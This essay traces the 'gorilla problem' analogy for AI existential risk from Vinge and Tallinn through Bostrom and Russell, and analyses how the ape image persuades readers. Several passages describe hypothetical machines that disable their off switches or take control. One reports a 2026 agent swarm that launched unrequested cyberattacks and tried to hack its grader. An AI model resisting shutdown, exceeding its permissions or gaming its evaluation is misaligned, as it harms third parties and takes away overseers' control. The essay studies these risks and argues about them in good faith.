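# The gorilla problem as an image in writing about AI risk

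## What the gorilla problem says

The gorilla problem is the question of whether people could build artificial intelligence (AI) far more intelligent than themselves without their survival coming to depend on what it does. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, yet the survival of gorillas depends mostly on whether people clear or spare their forests and hunt or protect the animals. The usual explanation is that people are more intelligent. If engineers build machines far more intelligent than people, then people might stand to those machines roughly as gorillas now stand to people.

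Writers on AI risk have drawn the same comparison with chimpanzees and orangutans. *Ape image* is a convenient term for any use of what has happened to apes under humans to picture what could happen to humans under AI. *Gorilla problem* is narrower because it refers to one question with its own definition.

### Two standard statements

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) wrote that humans owe their dominant position among animals to the distinctive capabilities of the human brain. If machine brains came to surpass human brains in general intelligence, he wrote, the resulting superintelligence could become extremely powerful, "possibly beyond our control". The fate of humankind would then "depend on the actions of the machine superintelligence", just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

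Bostrom claims that humans would depend on such machines if they existed. Dependence need not end badly. A patient under anaesthetic depends entirely on the surgeon and usually comes out better off. Bostrom adds that humans get to make the first move, since they would build the machine. He asks whether they could build a "seed" AI, an initial system that then improves itself, and set its starting conditions so that humanity survives what follows.

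The computer scientist Stuart Russell named the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that around ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally created the genetic lineage that led to modern humans, and that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans "deign to allow". Humans do not want to be in that position with superintelligent machines, so Russell defines the gorilla problem as the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" once they share the world with machines considerably more intelligent than they are.

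Losing supremacy is different from losing autonomy. Supremacy means having more power than others, and in the usual approach to AI, according to Russell's essay *If We Succeed* (2022), power is the ability to achieve one's own objectives whatever others want or do. Autonomy concerns who makes the decisions, and it can shrink without any struggle for power. *Human Compatible* gives the example of a worker in an online-shopping warehouse whose robots bring her the storage bins. She gets more done than her predecessors did, but algorithms decide where she stands and which item she picks. A whole society organized this way could leave humans alive and richer but in charge of little. The gorilla problem covers that outcome as well as a violent seizure of power.

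### The machines and the danger

In *Letter from Utopia*, Andy Fitch interviews Bostrom and quotes his working definition of a *superintelligence* as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest". AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Ke Jie at the board game Go in 2017, was superhuman at Go but far from a superintelligence, because it could do nothing else.

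In a 2022 essay, Russell warns against imagining a single scale on which machines climb past humans. A search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well and cannot remember, so AI will not overtake human intelligence at a single moment. By the time a system is general in every branch of cognition, Russell expects it to be far ahead of people in many of them, because computers have much more speed, memory and input bandwidth. "More intelligent than humans" is therefore shorthand for a wide lead across many kinds of task.

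A machine could have such a lead and do no harm. Much of the worry concerns *misaligned AI*, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. Russell illustrates this with the software that selects content on social media. Designers typically set it to maximise the probability that a user clicks on what it presents. The software can raise that probability by presenting items the user likes, but also by changing the user to be more predictable, which makes it easier to choose items the user will click on. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so an algorithm that learns to maximise clicks can learn to push people towards extremes, even though nobody asked for that and the software, in Russell's judgement, is not particularly intelligent.

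A 2026 case at the AI developer OpenAI involved far more capable software. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, describes a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei thinks a similarly misaligned swarm with greater capabilities could have caused a catastrophe.

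An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. The plainest example is an asteroid large enough to kill everyone. The gorillas are still alive, so they better illustrate the loss of control. If humans survived but machines made every important decision, and humans could never reverse this, that would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone had enough to eat.

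All this was a remote prospect when Bostrom and Russell wrote their books, but it no longer is. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI "is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain". His September essay attributes a drastic acceleration since about the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace in September. Anthropic has since disclosed a delay in training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), though ABC News'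 *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes an industry split over whether to coordinate a slowdown.

### A question and a conclusion

Russell defines the gorilla problem as the question of whether humans can keep control, which leaves the answer open. Other writers use the same comparison with gorillas to conclude that humans would lose control.

Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a catalogue from the research group AI Impacts, call the argument for this conclusion the *second species argument*: humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, AI will in effect be a species with abilities superior to human ones, and "Therefore AI will dominate humans". The version in AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* ends with a stronger conclusion, that people will no longer control the future and that most of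 its value will be gone. Domination alone would not establish this, since humans dominate cats and few people think that the future of cats has lost most of its value.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell grants that it is "logically possible" for superintelligent machines to take over the world and subjugate or eliminate the human race. If we knew nothing more than that, he argues, the only plausible response would be to ban the development of general-purpose, human-level AI. He opposes a ban because he estimates the economic value of such AI in the thousands of trillions of dollars and doubts that anyone could enforce a prohibition. Progress happens on whiteboards in research labs around the world, and nobody knows in advance which equations to forbid. He instead looks for a specific fault in how people build AI that engineers could correct.

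The 2022 essay gives the reasoning in three steps. Human intelligence gives humans power over the world and over other species. Humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence. Therefore humans face "the problem of retaining power, forever, over entities" far more powerful than themselves. This conclusion describes a task and leaves open whether humans will succeed at it.

Russell's answer to the gorilla problem depends on how the machines are designed. In what he calls the standard model of AI, designers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. But people are bad at stating completely and correctly what they want, like the characters in stories who use their third wish to undo the first two. A highly competent machine with a wrongly stated objective would pursue it anyway, and might take steps in advance to stop anyone from interfering. Russell therefore thinks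 the standard model makes a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable". He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about the true objective, and he is hopeful about this design because he expects it to make them easier to control and more deferential to people.

Someone who asks the question may also lean towards the conclusion. Grace and Young list Russell and Bostrom among the people who have discussed the second species argument favourably, though in a footnote Young gives an 80% probability that a listed person endorsed the argument at the time of the quoted words. Russell's inclusion fits the premise that intelligence gives humans their power over other species. It fits the words "will dominate" less well, because half of his project is to show how humans could stay in control.

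Some readers move from the question to a conclusion within a few lines. Chirag Shah of the University of Washington, writing in Information Matters, faithfully restates Russell's problem as whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy among much more intelligent machines. Shah then answers "Not really" to the question of whether people can control AI.

The distinction matters because a reader needs much less evidence to take the question seriously than to accept the conclusion. The question is worth taking seriously if a loss of control is a real possibility. The conclusion also requires that superior intelligence is enough for dominance, and that nothing humans do while building the machines would change the result. Amodei's November essay shows that someone can believe humans could lose control while denying that they must. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling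 "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He argues that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong. His position is coherent, though he runs a company that builds such models and so has an interest in the view that careful builders can manage the danger.

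### Terms for the image itself

In the gorilla problem analogy, the *source*, or familiar case, is the relation between humans and apes, and the *target*, or case to be understood, is the relation between AI and humans. Humans are the stronger party in the source and the weaker party in the target, so a reader who applies the analogy has to take the gorilla's place.

An *intuition pump* is a short imagined case that makes a conclusion feel plausible without proving it. Grace and Young give one in the caption to a picture of an orangutan, beside their summary of the second species argument: "Should orangutans have felt safe inventing humans, if they had had the choice?" Most people will immediately answer no, even if they know nothing about how an AI system works.

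*Framing* is the choice of which aspect of a subject to put first, which affects how an audience judges the rest. Amodei's September essay opens with the diseases that AI could cure and the death of his father from an illness that became curable a few years later, and only then turns to the risk of losing control of AI systems. Russell opens his chapter on overly intelligent AI with the gorillas, although elsewhere in the book he writes that success in AI could bring a golden age for humanity. Both men expect very large benefits and see a serious danger, but someone who had read only those opening pages would probably take Amodei for an enthusiast and Russell for an opponent.

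## How the image spread from 1993 to 2026

Russell named the gorilla problem, but the comparison behind it is much older. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Writers added apes to the comparison more than a century later, at first as one of several kinds of animal.

### Chimpanzees among other animals, 1993 to 2009

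In March 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A slightly changed version appeared that winter in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, which had readers well outside aerospace.

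The chimpanzees come in when Vinge answers the mathematician I. J. Good. In the 1960s Good had written that the first "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought that Good had seen the runaway growth of intelligence but had not followed it to its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". (The version under the title *Technological Singularity* has the same three animals and differs only in small points of wording.)

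Vinge argues here that a lesser intelligence cannot use a greater one as its tool, and a robin illustrates that as well as a chimpanzee does. His argument does not depend on chimpanzees being close relatives of humans, and he does not discuss what humans have done to them.

Vinge comes closer to the later image when he asks how bad a "Post-Human era" could be. He writes that physical extinction is one possibility, but perhaps not the scariest, and asks his readers to "Think of the different ways we relate to animals." He then paraphrases a rule that Good had proposed as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge likes the rule but reports that most of his friends don't believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior would gain by following it. He also insists that humans are "the initiators" of the process and can choose its starting conditions. Bostrom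 made the same point in 2014, when he wrote that humans get the first move.

In 1997 Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, raised a similar idea in the *Times Higher Education* article *Come in humans, your time is up* (Warwick, 1997). He asked how humans could be sure of keeping their "number one position on earth", with other animals and life-forms subservient to them, and he thought their reign would end before long. The novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who died in 2008, reasoned in much the same way in an interview quoted in Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion*. Like Warwick, he did not single out apes. He said that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creature, although they are neither the fastest nor the strongest.

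Bostrom, too, had nearly the whole argument before he added gorillas to it. In 2009 the website Edge asked scientists and other thinkers its annual question, "What will change everything?", and he answered "superintelligence". He began by saying that humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. He then discussed ways of improving human brains, followed by machines, and wrote that humanity's future might depend on how people designed the first self-improving system. The preface of his 2014 book opens with almost the same contrast, with claws in place of teeth. By then he had added the gorillas to illustrate a view he already held for other reasons.

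### Gorillas in Sydney and Cambridge, 2012

Other people were talking about gorillas by then. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and a founding engineer of Skype, visited Australia in July 2012 to give a lecture at the University of Sydney, Tallinn (2012), *The Intelligence Stairway*, as part of a public series. He also told Asher Moses of the Melbourne newspaper *The Age*, "It really sucks to be the number two intelligent species on this planet", and added that you can just ask gorillas. Estonian World's *Rise of The Machines* reprints Moses's article.

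Besides joking, Tallinn explained his reasoning. He said gorillas will go extinct, even though humans are not conspiring against them, because humans are the dominant species and are rearranging the environment, so that land which used to produce forests now produces cities. He feared that a superintelligence might do the same to humans by changing the planet's atmosphere or soil for its own purposes. 33rd Square's *Founder of Skype Speaks About The Existential Risk Of AI* (2012) repeated the remarks for technology readers on 19 July and credited them to the *Sydney Morning Herald*.

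Vinge had used chimpanzees only to show that humans do not serve animals. Tallinn used gorillas to show how a species can lose everything to a cleverer one that means it no harm. A speaker recorded at Big Think, a website of short talks by experts, made the same point by saying that gorillas could save themselves only by ganging up on humans, which they cannot do.

In November 2012, the University of Cambridge announced that Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees proposed to found a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Price asked people to imagine competing for resources with the dominant species, and gave gorillas as an example. He said gorillas are going extinct because humans control the environment in ways that suit humans, not because humans are "actively hostile towards them".

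Price's sentence has the same structure as Tallinn's, including the denial of hostility, and he probably got the gorilla image from Tallinn. According to the University of Cambridge, a chance meeting with Tallinn first interested Price in the risks of AI. Tallinn told Price that in pessimistic moments he expected an AI accident to kill him sooner than cancer or a heart condition would. But the announcement doesn't connect the gorillas with Tallinn.

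Bostrom's source for the image is even harder to identify. He was writing about the same risks in the same years, and anyone looking for an example of a strong animal at the mercy of humans may well think of a gorilla independently.

### Bostrom's readers and audiences, 2014 and 2015

Tallinn and Price both said that gorillas were heading for extinction and explained why. Bostrom's preface left out the forests and the cities and claimed only that the fate of gorillas depends on humans. This weaker claim is safer, because it would remain true even if conservationists saved every gorilla alive.

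Many people came across the sentence without opening the book. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, included a version of it in the pre-order notice for *Superintelligence*. The Oxford Martin School, another part of the university, also used it on a web page for the book dated 3 July 2014. For the launch, however, the Oxford Martin School (2014) replaced the gorillas with "many animal species", which is as accurate but much less memorable.

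Journalists and reviewers repeated the gorilla comparison. In October 2014 the physicist Marcelo Gleiser wrote about Bostrom's book for the science and culture blog 13.7. Gleiser (2014) mentioned the illegal hunting of gorillas and the efforts to preserve them, and asked whether humans would become "the future gorillas", their fate dependent on the goodwill of the new machines. Bostrom had written only about actions, so the mention of goodwill was Gleiser's addition. The South African site TechCentral quoted the whole sentence from the preface in an article about Elon Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings at the time.

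The book sold well, and Bostrom became a public figure. In January 2015 he said in an interview with NPR (2015) that humanity might reach technological maturity this century and should be careful not to "screw up along the path". That year he also gave a talk at TED, a conference that puts its talks online, in which he used chimpanzees instead of gorillas.

The change suited Bostrom's argument. According to Amara's transcript, he showed pictures of Kanzi, an ape who had learned 200 lexical tokens, and the physicist Ed Witten. (Bostrom counted Kanzi as a chimpanzee, but Kanzi was a bonobo, a closely related species.) Bostrom said their brains are "basically the same thing", except that one is a little larger and perhaps wired somewhat differently. He argued that the two are only 250,000 generations from their last common ancestor, too few for very complicated new machinery to evolve. Relatively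 minor changes in the brain had therefore led from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental missiles, and he concluded that further changes to whatever does the thinking could also have enormous consequences. The gorilla sentence in the preface doesn't include this argument about how small the difference is.

Bostrom also placed chimpanzees on a scale of intelligence. In his account, AI would climb slowly past the mouse and the chimpanzee, reach the village idiot, and pass the physicist Ed Witten moments later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had been making this case since the early 2000s, had made a similar comparison with the village idiot and Einstein in a 2008 book chapter.

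Later in the talk, Bostrom used apes to answer the objection that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine. He asked, "Why haven't the chimpanzees flicked the off-switch to humanity, or the neanderthals?" His answer was that humans are intelligent adversaries who foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be better at this. By 2015, then, he was using apes both to explain why intelligence matters and to cast doubt on the off switch as a safety measure.

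In November of that year the *New Yorker* published a long profile of Bostrom, *The Doomsday Invention*. Khatchadourian (2015) reported in it that Bostrom "sometimes notes" the trajectories of people and gorillas, "with one species dominating the planet and the other at the edge of annihilation". This is good evidence that Bostrom made the comparison habitually, not just once in a preface. The wording is the reporter's own, though, and it is grimmer than the preface. Khatchadourian also described Bostrom's fears, in their simplest form, as the evolutionary worry that a smarter competitor might outmatch humanity. Readers could easily have thought Bostrom was predicting that humans would decline as gorillas had, when in the preface he says only that humans would no longer be the ones deciding.

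### Russell supplies the name, 2017 to 2020

Russell was using the name by April 2017, two years before *Human Compatible*. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) said that "we might call this 'the gorilla problem'", meaning the problem of creating something more intelligent than your own species. He said that the ancestors of gorillas did this a few million years ago, and that now we can ask the gorillas whether it was a good idea. He showed them holding a meeting, where they concluded that it had been a terrible idea, and the audience laughed when he pointed out the "existential sadness" in their eyes.

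Russell named the problem and added the idea that the apes' own line produced the cleverer species. In earlier versions, that species simply appeared alongside gorillas or chimpanzees. Russell's change makes the apes more like AI developers, who may come to regret what they are making, although the apes never chose to produce humans.

The talk also set the pattern for Russell's later use of the image, which was to make the audience uneasy before he introduced a fault that he thought engineers could repair. He said the only way to remove the queasy feeling altogether would be to stop doing AI, and as an AI researcher "I'm not having that." He then asked what exactly could go wrong, and answered with the story of King Midas, who got precisely what he asked for and starved. His 2019 book keeps both images and gives the gorilla problem a written definition that later authors could cite.

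In 2020 the name entered the field's standard textbook, with the fourth edition of Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. According to the speaker's biography for the 2017 talk, more than 1,300 universities in 118 countries already used the book. The gorilla problem appears in the introductory chapter, in a section on the risks and benefits of AI. Russell and Norvig first discuss nearer dangers, including autonomous weapons, surveillance, biased decisions and job losses. They then turn to machines that surpass humans, and use the gorillas to explain the computing pioneer Alan Turing's warning that such machines might take control.

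Students who start the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook at the beginning read about the gorilla problem before they learn any algorithms. The third edition, published a decade earlier, discussed the possibility that AI might end the human race in its second-to-last chapter, which many courses never reach.

The textbook also revised the biology. In the talk and in *Human Compatible*, the ancestors of gorillas produce humans. In the textbook, gorillas and humans both descend from a primate that is now extinct. The date also changes, from "a few million years ago" in the talk to about ten million in *Human Compatible* and about seven million in the textbook. These changes don't affect the comparison much, but they show that Russell treated the story as an illustration he could adjust.

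### A label for others to cite, 2017 to 2024

Writers also kept using the chimpanzee comparison, which had no special name. In December 2017 Yudkowsky used it in a reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, who had argued that an explosive growth of machine intelligence was impossible. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a later post on an online forum, cites that reply and describes the chimpanzees as "a common analogy" for the relation between very intelligent machines and people. In June 2020 the philosopher Magnus Vinding wrote in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that people often present the prospect of smarter-than-human AI through this one simple analogy, and argued that it is in many ways false (Vinding, 2020). His choice to write an essay against the analogy also suggests that it was in common use.

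Two more writers took up the idea in 2020. In *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote that humanity controls its own destiny in a way that chimpanzees and blackbirds do not, and that it could lose this position to a more intelligent machine. In *AGI Safety from First Principles*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wanted to give an argument that people could examine step by step, which he called the "second species" argument. He mentioned that Russell had called the same concern the gorilla problem. Ngo's phrase closely resembles Tallinn's joke about the "number two intelligent species", but nothing suggests that he borrowed it.

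Ngo's version doesn't rely on the comparison with apes, which made it more useful to people who wanted to test the reasoning. Grace and Young's catalogue later adopted his name for it. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists these writers together as having expressed the same basic worry. From about this time, the gorilla problem appeared in the footnotes of technical reports as well as in talks and popular books.

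Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind and was running another, brought the image to a different readership in 2023 with *The Coming Wave*, a book about whether societies can contain powerful technologies. He used Russell's name for the problem and connected it to containment, pointing out that gorillas are much stronger than people, yet people keep them in zoos. Suleyman's business was building AI, whereas Bostrom and Russell were professors when they wrote their books, so his warning was harder to dismiss as an outsider's ignorance of the technology. In 2024 an essay for Project Syndicate, which supplies commentary to newspapers in many countries, opened with the gorilla problem.

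### New uses and a different gorilla, 2025 and 2026

Russell, who named the gorilla problem, was still describing it eight years after the TED talk. In December 2025 he explained it on *The Diary of a CEO*, Steven Bartlett's long-form interview podcast. Early in 2026 he made the same comparison in the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt*, with chimpanzees instead of gorillas.

Between 2017 and 2026, Stuart Russell's audience changed more than his example did. In 2017 he was speaking to people who had just seen a program beat one of the world's best Go players, and he had to persuade them that machines might one day make better decisions than humans outside a game. By 2026 many people used AI at work, and the leaders of AI companies were discussing slowing its development. The image had also become familiar enough to attract criticism, including a critique Mike Brock published in 2026.

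In *The Digital Gorilla*, which appeared in February 2026, the gorilla is the AI, whereas Russell's gorilla stands for people. The title draws on the English idiom of the gorilla in the room, a presence so big and strong that everyone else has to reckon with it. A reader who expected Russell's image would get the roles backwards, and a count of how often that image appears in writing about AI should exclude the paper.

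### Why it caught on

It is much easier to document who used the image than to show why others copied it. Brevity must have helped, since Bostrom's comparison fits into one sentence that a news site could print whole and a publicist could put into an advance notice. Readers can follow it without any knowledge of computers, and they already know that people are cleverer than gorillas and that gorillas are endangered. Vinge's essay, which runs to many pages about networks, hardware and the limits of prediction, has no passage as easy to quote.

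Brevity cannot be the whole explanation, because Tallinn's 2012 version was shorter and funnier, yet later authors cite Russell instead. Russell's version had a name, which made it easier to refer to. Ngo could mention the gorilla problem in a few words, and Suleyman could count on some of his readers having heard of it. The name also sounds like that of an established problem, such as "the trolley problem" in ethics, which may have made the idea more respectable than a remark about gorillas in a newspaper interview.

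Russell's standing probably also helped. In 2015 many AI researchers dismissed the worries of philosophers and software entrepreneurs, and Khatchadourian found that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. It was harder for them to dismiss Russell, who had written the textbook from which many of them had learned the subject. His TED talk had 1,465,832 views on TED's site when one transcript was made, and many students were required to read the textbook. The size of these audiences does not show how many people remembered the gorilla image or repeated it.

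A search for "the gorilla problem" will find writers who use Russell's term but miss most of those who compare humans with chimpanzees in passing, so the named version looks more dominant than it was. In 2020, Vinding treated the chimpanzee analogy as commonplace without mentioning a name for it, which suggests that the comparison would have spread to some extent without Russell's term.

The comparison probably has several independent origins, so some of what looks like spreading may be reinvention. Warwick and Clarke both reasoned from human dominance over other animals to machines without relying on apes. Great apes are an obvious example for anyone making that argument, because they are the animals most like humans and several of them are endangered. Russell's name for the comparison, "the gorilla problem", can be traced from one author to the next with some confidence, since Ngo and Suleyman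 both use it.

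## How the image leads a reader from apes to machines

Bostrom discusses gorillas in one sentence of his preface, and Russell in one paragraph of his book. Both lead the reader from a fact about animals that hardly anyone disputes to a worry about machines that nobody had built. Four passages show how they do this: the 2014 preface, the off-switch remark in Bostrom's TED talk a year later, the opening of chapter 5 of *Human Compatible*, and Russell's explanation of the gorilla problem on *The Diary of a CEO* in December 2025.

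### The steps the passages share

Bostrom begins with the reader's head: "Inside your cranium is the thing that does the reading." He contrasts human brains with the muscles and claws of other animals, then explains how brains made humans dominant. A "modest advantage in general intelligence" led to language, technology and complex social organization, and the advantage compounded because each generation built on earlier achievements. He then turns to machines and mentions gorillas last, in a single clause.

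By then the reader has probably agreed that intelligence matters more than strength, and has read that a more intelligent machine could become very powerful. The gorillas illustrate what it means to live alongside something that powerful, and aren't needed as evidence for either earlier point.

The passages draw on five steps. The author grants that apes are stronger than people, attributes human power to intelligence, points out that the apes' fate depends on humans, puts the audience in the apes' place, and raises the question he wants to discuss. The order varies, and Russell leaves out the apes' strength both times.

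| Step | Preface, 2014 | TED talk, 2015 | Chapter 5, 2019 | Interview, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apes are stronger | Yes, but of "other animals" in general | Yes, four minutes before the off switch | No | No |
| Intelligence gives humans their power | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The apes' fate is in human hands | Yes | Yes, four minutes before the off switch | Yes | Yes |
| The audience takes the apes' place | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, apparently at the host's suggestion |
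| The author's own question | How could people control a superintelligence? | Could people switch it off? | Can humans keep their supremacy and autonomy? | How can people keep power over something more powerful? |

Russell can leave out strength because his readers know that gorillas are strong. He needs to address it in his next chapter, where he lists arguments by well-known AI researchers whom he declines to name. One argument is that horses have superhuman strength and nobody worries about proving that horses are safe. Russell replies that strength is not intelligence, and that a horse's strength does not equip it to take over the world.

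He also spends less time than Bostrom on how intelligence leads to power. Chapter 5 presents this as something "we understand" already. The book's first chapter has prepared the reader by defining humans as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. In the interview the definition is shorter still: intelligence is "the ability to bring about what you want in the world". If that is what the word means, a more intelligent machine is better at getting its way by definition, and few listeners will stop to question the step. (Whether intelligence in this sense really explains human dominance over apes is a separate matter.)

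Russell's chapter quickly moves the reader from the human's position to the gorilla's. He ends a remark about the gorillas' future with the words "we deign to allow", and in the next sentence turns to what we do not want for ourselves. *Deign* is a haughty word and "we" includes the reader, who therefore looks down on the gorillas just before worrying about ending up like them.

In the interview *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (The Diary Of CEO, 2025), the host, Steven Bartlett, seems to make the step from apes to machines himself. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the back-and-forth suggests that Bartlett concludes "maybe we become the gorillas" and Russell answers "Exactly, yeah." Bartlett then says the reasoning makes perfect sense to him, and asks whether it has any fault and why people don't stop. Russell answers only the second question, describing the enormous economic value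 that people expect from the technology, so they miss a good chance to discuss where the comparison might fail.

### Builders, sparrows and ancestors

Right after the passage about gorillas, Bostrom writes, "We do have one advantage: we get to build the stuff." The publisher's description of his book rephrases this as the better-known "we get to make the first move". The image puts the reader in the gorilla's place, but Bostrom quickly points to a difference, since gorillas had no part in designing humans.

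Bostrom adds that people could in principle build a superintelligence that protects human values, but that controlling one looks quite difficult. They will probably get only one chance, because an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would stop them from replacing it or changing its preferences. The gorilla image cannot illustrate that the first attempt matters because there may not be a second.

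Before the preface of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tells another animal story, in which the animals choose to bring a dangerous creature into their midst despite a warning. Some sparrows decide that life would be easier if they had an owl to help build their nests and watch for the neighbourhood cat. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls. An elder bird replies that finding an owl egg will be hard enough, and that they can think about taming once they have raised the owl. Most of the flock flies off to look for an egg. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

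Russell combines both ideas in one story by making the apes the builders. His chapter opens with the remark that "making something smarter than yourself could be a bad idea", so the reader is thinking about makers before any gorilla appears. Then the ancestors of gorillas create the human line. Russell asks how the gorillas feel about this and answers that the consensus "would be very negative indeed". The reader now sees the story both as the ancestor who created humans and as the descendant who has to live with the result. Millions of years separate these two roles for gorillas, but an AI developer could be in both within one career.

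By adding "accidentally" in brackets, Russell concedes that no ape chose this. Carlsmith is more explicit in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He writes that chimpanzees, "given the choice and power", should be careful about building humans. He then objects that chimpanzees did not intentionally steer the evolution that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build intelligent machines. Bostrom says something similar in the sentence right after his gorilla comparison. Russell saves this point for later chapters, so his reader stays uneasy for longer.

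Russell tells the story a little differently in his interview on The Diary Of A CEO. He says that the human line "branched off" from the gorilla line, which is more neutral than saying that the gorillas' ancestors created it, although the gorillas still look at humans and wonder whether it was a good idea. He also says that humans could make gorillas extinct in a couple of weeks if they chose, and he defines the gorilla problem as the problem that gorillas face with respect to humans. In *Human Compatible* it was an open question about the human future. A listener who knows only the interview hears about a contest that the weaker species has already lost. Russell reopens the question soon afterwards, when he says he thinks it is possible to build machines whose only purpose is to further human interests.

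### Chimpanzees and the off switch

Bostrom's TED talk has two passages about chimpanzees and power, and the second depends on the first. About seven minutes into Amara's transcript of the talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he says that a chimpanzee is, pound for pound, about twice as strong as a fit man, yet the fate of Kanzi "and his pals" depends much more on what humans do than on what chimpanzees do. This restates the gorilla sentence from the preface and adds a measurement and a named animal.

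Four minutes later, he has just described a machine that is told to make people smile and does so by sticking electrodes into their facial muscles. He expects the audience to object that people would simply shut it off. He first answers that shutting a system down is hard once people depend on it, and asks where the off switch to the internet is. He then brings in the chimpanzees, which never switched humanity off, and adds, "They certainly had reasons." Humans do have an off switch, he says, "right here". The transcript notes a choking sound, so he was presumably pointing at his throat.

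The joke works because of the earlier remark about strength. A chimpanzee could throttle a man, but people plan better. Unlike the passive gorillas in his preface, these chimpanzees have a motive and the strength to act on it, and they still lose. People in the audience who had assumed they controlled the switch find that they are in the position of the chimpanzees, who never reached it.

The remark shows that a cleverer opponent could protect its off switch, but not why a machine would. Humans resist anyone who tries to kill them because evolution gave them a fear of death, which people need not build into a computer. Bostrom had given a reason a minute or so earlier, using the example of a machine whose goal is to solve a difficult mathematical problem. Such a machine would treat people as threats because they could prevent it from solving the problem.

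In chapter 5, Russell answers the same objection entirely in terms of motive, without relying on apes. He imagines a machine whose objective is to fetch the coffee. It has a reason to disable its off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article based on the book, Russell says that people can no more "just switch it off" than they can beat AlphaGo just by putting stones on the right squares. The coffee example is better than the chimpanzee example for a reader who suspects that the worry comes entirely from imagining computers as jealous or frightened.

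### Why an ape?

The argument doesn't strictly need a gorilla. OUP Canada's description of *Superintelligence* points out that human cleverness produced bulldozers and knives, which are stronger and sharper than any animal's muscles or teeth. It then suggests that machine brains could become as powerful relative to people as people are to "the other animals". This improves on the book's preface in one respect, because the bulldozer shows how brains beat muscle. But few readers will imagine themselves as one of "the other animals", since these include herring and mosquitoes.

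Readers can imagine being an ape more easily than being most other animals, because apes are close relatives with hands and expressive faces. The kinship also matters to Bostrom's argument that small changes to a brain can have huge effects, since a comparison with mice would suggest a much bigger difference between the brains. Russell's story would sound odd if it were about horses, because the human line split from the gorilla line a few million years ago but from the horse line much earlier.

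A gorilla's strength is obvious from a photograph. According to an article about Bostrom on the Oxford Martin School website, "In terms of muscle, gorillas outperform humans." The reader can therefore see that a large physical advantage did not help the gorillas. Without that advantage, a reader might suppose that they lost because they were weak. The fable of the sparrows and the owl does not show that intelligence was what counted, because sparrows are no match for an owl in any respect.

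Gorillas also suit the comparison because they are endangered but not extinct. Cattle depend on humans just as completely, but they are so numerous that the dependence is easy to overlook. The dodo's fate is already settled. The gorillas' future is still undecided and depends on people, just as humanity's would depend on machines in Bostrom's account.

The image's effect also depends on how the reader feels about the animal. Some writers choose ants. According to TED's Swedish description of *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a talk by the neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris, he warns that machines may come to treat people as people treat ants. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) argues that the danger lies in indifference, not malevolence, and that superintelligent beings might wipe out a city as readily as people destroy an anthill to build a motorway. Ants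 illustrate indifference well, but few people feel sorry for them, so a reader who is asked to imagine being the ant mostly learns how little an ant matters. Most people like gorillas and regret what is happening to them. They can pity a gorilla without despising it, and can extend that pity to themselves.

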